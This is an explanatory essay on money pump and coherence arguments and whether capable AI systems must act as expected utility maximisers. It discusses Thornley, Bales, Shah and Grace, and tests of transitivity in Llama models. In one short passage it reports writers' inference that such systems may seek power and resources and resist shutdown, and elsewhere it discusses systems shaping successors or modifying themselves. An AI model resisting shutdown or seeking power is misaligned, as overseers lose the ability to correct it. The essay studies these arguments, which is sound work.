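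George Schumm used boxes of Christmas ornaments in a different attempt to derive a cycle from intransitive indifference. Within each colour, the buyer can't distinguish neighbouring shades but prefers one extreme to the other, much like the coffee drinker. According to Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Hansson objected on p. 482 of his paper that the buyer needs the same intransitive pattern in three separate respects, and Gustafsson later agreed. The coffee drinker has this pattern only for sugar.

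In 2010 Gustafsson replaced the three colours with three events. Suppose that the roll of a die decides which cup the drinker gets:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

If the die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, she is indifferent between what Lottery 1 and Lottery 2 would give her. If it lands on 5 or 6, Lottery 2 gives her A and Lottery 1 gives her C. Lottery 2 is never worse for her and sometimes better, so she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 2 because of the middle column, and Lottery 1 to Lottery 3 because of the first column. The exploiter can now run the Upfront Money Pump with lotteries instead of cups.

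Mongin doesn't dispute the rule that the drinker should prefer a lottery that is never worse and sometimes better, but he thinks it applies less widely than Gustafsson supposed. It applies only if she believes that each event could happen. If she is certain that the die will never land on 1 or 2, she is indifferent between Lottery 1 and Lottery 3, and the cycle disappears.

Her preferences might also depend on the events themselves. Mongin imagines a rock climber who will climb Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) or Gran Paradiso (4,061) in a year's time. If his fitness is excellent, he will find all three equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrendous. If it is fair, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and each of the others. If the three columns stand for his possible levels of fitness, he has a strict preference in only one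 of them. He therefore has only one strict preference among the lotteries, which is too few for a cycle.

Using a die instead looks like an easy solution. Mongin replies that the climber would still be unsure of his fitness however the die landed, so he would have no definite preferences to put in the columns. But the prizes in the lotteries in Gustafsson's 2022 book can be uncertain. A prize could be a climb of Mont Blanc in whatever shape the climber is in by then. If the die has no connection with his fitness, his preferences among such prizes should be the same in every column. The die wouldn't work on someone superstitious about dice, but Gustafsson needs only one possible situation, so he could use another random device that this person doesn't care about.

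## Must a capable AI maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

Gustafsson and his critics disagree about whether certain preferences are irrational. Writers on AI safety have argued that capable AI systems won't have such preferences, because acting on them would leave the systems worse off. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) traces this idea to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the absence of "vulnerabilities" rather than from axioms. Omohundro discussed the idea again in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

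In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2019) gives the example of someone who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides because their preferences among Berkeley, San Francisco and a third city run in a circle. The example doesn't show which city to prefer. Similarly, someone with any of the six possible rankings of three pizza toppings will avoid paying to go in circles. Yudkowsky presents the example as one of "a large family of coherence theorems", all of which connect self-defeating behaviour with departures from expected utility theory.

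The resulting coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will not make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards when it could have avoided the loss.
2. An agent that does not act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to make such choices.
3. So a sufficiently capable AI system will act as an expected utility maximiser.

The system only has to choose as if it calculated utilities, whether or not it does. The conclusion matters to AI safety because, as Thornley notes, many writers infer from it that such systems will probably seek power and resources, and resist being shut down.

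### From "ought" to "will"

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, whereas the coherence argument is meant to show that real systems will satisfy them. Thornley points out that these are different conclusions and need different support.

Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation, which is too little to support a prediction about AI systems. If the second premise covers every possible situation, the first must too, and a system then counts as capable only if it would avoid a loss even in a series of 100 million offers that nobody will ever make. The first premise is far more believable if it covers only the losses a system is likely to face, but then the system needs to act as an expected utility maximiser only where failing to do so would lead to a loss.

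Hansson's questions about the offers and the trader therefore matter more here than in the dispute over rationality, because predicting what a system will do requires knowing which offers it will get. His point that people revise their preferences when new options appear also applies to AI systems. Developers retrain and replace their systems, so a system's preferences may change before a long series of trades is over.

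The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument premise by premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Neither he nor Thornley cites Hansson, but Bales similarly objects that there is no benefit in being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation.

### What immunity is worth

Developers work hard to make their AI systems competent, keep the best ones and increasingly use AI to improve them. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this process should tend to remove them. Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it would remove all such preferences.

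He compares AI systems with company boards, which also face strong competition. Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. The board's preferences are cyclic, even though no member's are. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

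A trader would need to know an AI system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer in order to exploit cycles in them. If the system has cyclic preferences among rare minerals, only someone with access to those minerals can profit. Satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory protects a system against only this kind of exploitation. A trader with the knowledge, motive and goods to carry it out could probably also cheat a system that satisfies the axioms, by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market.

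Making an AI maximise expected utility also takes effort that developers could put into teaching it to spot fraud. Calculating expected utilities exactly is computationally intractable if the system distinguishes enough possible states of the world, so it would have to simplify or approximate.

Bales describes a stranger drawback, which arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the first system has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and removes the circle by making its successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. But the first system prefers C to A, so in its view the successor will be paying to make things worse. The first system might therefore prefer to pass on its circular preferences and accept a small risk of exploitation.

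A defender of the coherence argument can reply that losses don't require an exploiter. Yudkowsky's taxi driver, for example, doesn't need to know anything about the passenger's preferences. Similarly, a system that manages a company's metal stocks might swap steel for copper, copper for aluminium and aluminium for steel as each came up for sale, paying a fee every time. The sellers would be ordinary businesses, and a rival with consistent preferences could charge less than the company because it wouldn't pay those fees.

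Bales acknowledges such cases, but says they justify only immunity to losses likely to arise on their own. Only an adversary could search for an obscure weakness and build a series of offers around it. That may be easier to do to an AI system than to a person, because an adversary might get hold of its code. The pressure to maximise expected utility therefore depends on what the system does. It will be strong for a system that trades all day against well-informed rivals and very weak for one that helps children with homework. Bales suggests that capable systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

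### The missing theorem

The second premise also has problems. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. These preferences violate continuity. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the system still prefers A− to B. It will then pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of C, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. The payment may seem excessive, but it isn't pointless, because it removes the risk of C. Bales imagines a system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and its designers might want it to pay to avoid even a tiny chance of that outcome.

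Thornley goes further and denies that any theorem supports the second premise. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, links expected utility theory to the four axioms but isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Omohundro's derivation leaves out completeness and continuity.

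The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to move from situation 1 to situation 2, and another cent to move from 2 to 3. If nobody can pump it for money, it must demand at least two cents to move from 3 back to 1, since otherwise a trader could lead it round the loop at a profit. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move. Shah agreed that the missing assumption of completeness was important, but he thought it unfair to accuse other writers of a major error, since people who describe a theorem in plain English seldom list every assumption.

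### Gaps in a system's preferences

Completeness matters because an agent with gaps in its preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility. Suppose a system owns a Fabergé egg, A, and can't compare it with a wedding album, B. Let A− be the egg minus one dollar. The system prefers A to A−, but a dollar is too small a difference to settle the comparison with the album, so the system has no preference between A− and B either.

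A trader first offers the system the album in exchange for its egg. The system may accept, since it doesn't prefer the egg. The trader then offers the egg back for a dollar. The system may accept this too, since it doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. It would then have lost a dollar just to get its own egg back, even if it had known about both offers in advance.

Its preferences permit this loss but don't force it. Thornley proposes a simple rule to prevent it: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The system turned down A when it swapped the egg for the album. A− is worse than A, so the rule makes the system keep the album.

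The rule never makes such a system act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can use backward induction. Suppose the rule forbids an option, Y, because the system turned down a better one, X. By transitivity, the system also prefers X to any option Z that it likes less than Y, so the rule forbids Z too and can't push the system into it. The only remaining danger is a choice in which every option is worse than X, but a system using backward induction would foresee this and take X while it could.

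This is easier to follow than resolute choice, which requires the stamp collector to refuse a swap she wants. The owner of the egg can keep the album without refusing anything it prefers.

The rule requires the system to remember what it turned down. If two systems both hold the album and are offered the egg for a dollar, but only one of them used to own the egg, the rule forbids the swap only for that one. Like resolute choice, this conflicts with decision-tree separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why anyone should accept this principle when an agent could look at all the offers and plan ahead. Gustafsson has an answer if the question is what rationality requires, because he regards missed options as sunk costs. But that gives no reason to think that developers won't build a system that remembers those options and so avoids losses, even if he considers its method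 irrational.

Gustafsson also has a money pump for completeness that is meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution, that an agent should avoid a later choice that might leave it worse off if reaching that choice can't leave it better off. In the example, the system should then keep the egg, since the album is no better and the next offer could cost it a dollar. But a system that reliably follows Thornley's rule knows it won't accept the next offer, so it has little reason for caution.

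Following the rule gradually makes the system's choices look more complete. Once the system has turned down the egg, it will no longer choose A− over the album, just as if it preferred the album. Its choices will look fully complete only when, for every pair of options it can't compare, it has turned down something better than one of them. That could take a very long time or never happen.

Chance creates a harder problem. Suppose a system manages a park and can't compare birds with flowers. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets:

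| | Nesting pairs of birds | Flower beds |
|---|---|---|
| Offer if heads | +3 | −1 |
| Offer if tails | −1 | +3 |
| Average if it accepts either | +1 | +1 |

The system doesn't prefer accepting either offer to refusing it, so it might refuse whichever one it gets. But a plan to accept whichever offer it gets would give it more birds and more flowers on average. Thornley's rule doesn't help, because after the toss neither accepting nor refusing is worse than anything the system has turned down. If the system wants more of both on average, it should commit to that plan before the toss.

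*Why Not Subagents?* discusses a similar argument that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them through advance commitments or self-modification. In the park, the system would act as if three flower beds were worth more than one pair of birds, and three pairs of birds worth more than one flower bed. If it received enough offers at different rates, it would have to settle on a single exchange rate to avoid missing such gains.

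The system might still have no real preference between birds and flowers, and might have picked the rate arbitrarily. But the coherence argument is only about how a system acts, so an arbitrary rate would be enough. Bales, who is interested in modelling behaviour, suspects that an argument from exploitation can support completeness, though he doesn't develop it. Such an argument would need to assume that the system knows roughly which offers may come and how likely they are, and that it can commit itself before they do. A system that meets unfamiliar offers one at a time has much less reason to fill the gaps in its preferences beforehand.

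### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if both premises were true, we might learn very little from the conclusion. In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), Shah argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. An agent whose preferences seem circular in this way may just like bananas best at noon, carrots best at one o'clock and apples best at two. Each penny then buys what it wants at that time, so none is wasted.

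The same trick works for any agent. If we give the agent's whole history of actions a utility of 1 and every other history 0, the agent maximises expected utility by doing exactly what it did. Even a robot that twitches forever maximises expected utility if it values twitching.

The description also undermines the first premise. An agent that values ending up with the apple after three payments hasn't lost anything by its own standards, so there is no mistake for a more capable system to avoid. We get a prediction only if we limit what the agent can care about. If it cares only about which fruit it has and how much money is left, the three swaps are a clear loss. But we need a separate argument that a future system will care about such things, and not about the exact sequence of its own actions. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will pursue goals, but they aren't coherence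 arguments.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that there is still pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This might happen in a system that already cares about ordinary results. If a delivery company's system wants parcels to arrive sooner but keeps sending vans in circles, its developers have a reason to correct it, and so does the system if it can change itself. The developers wouldn't be reassured to hear that its behaviour perfectly maximises a preference for driving in circles. But this pressure comes from wanting the parcels to arrive sooner. It applies to systems that people build to get results, and we can infer little from it about a system that has no such aim.

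Bales similarly concludes that studying a system's preferences may be more useful than proving that it maximises something, if we have to know roughly what those preferences are before we can learn anything about the system from expected utility theory.

### How consistently language models choose

Researchers can test some of this on existing systems. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) measured the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama language models, using five sets of options and six ways of presenting them.

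Such tests are complicated because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The study therefore used two definitions of transitivity. Under the first, weak stochastic transitivity, a language model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must pick A over C at least half the time. The second, called a mixture model, allows the language model to use a different ranking on each occasion, as long as every ranking is transitive.

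The definitions can give different results. If a model uses the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol equally often, it will pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. This violates the first definition but not the second, since each ranking is transitive. If each frequency were 80 per cent, the choices would violate the second definition too. A transitive ranking can match at most two of the three choices, so mixing such rankings can't produce frequencies that add up to more than 200 per cent, and these add up to 240.

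The study made 600 statistical comparisons, covering two definitions, ten models, five sets and six formats. Only a few counted against transitivity, most often when the chances of winning appeared as percentages. All of these involved models that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, and none involved the base models. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both definitions at once. Training that makes a model more useful to people evidently doesn't always make its choices more consistent, although the models tested are small and old by the standards of 2026.

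A test like this can't detect gaps in a model's preferences, because a model that has to choose between the egg and the album will name one whether or not it has a preference. Researchers would also have to make the egg slightly worse and see whether the model's choices changed.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested how several models divide money among investments. Their choices were economically coherent, and the study could estimate their attitudes to risk. But economically irrelevant features of the menu could also affect what they chose. The study leaves open whether the same preferences would persist when a model reasons at length or makes decisions outside investing.

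A model whose choices depend on the menu could cost its client money even if its preferences are not cyclic. Suppose a model always picks whichever of two equally good funds is listed first. A broker who earns a fee on each switch could reverse the list every week. One could describe the model as maximising a utility function that favours the first fund on the list. By that standard it would lose nothing, but its client would still pay the fees.
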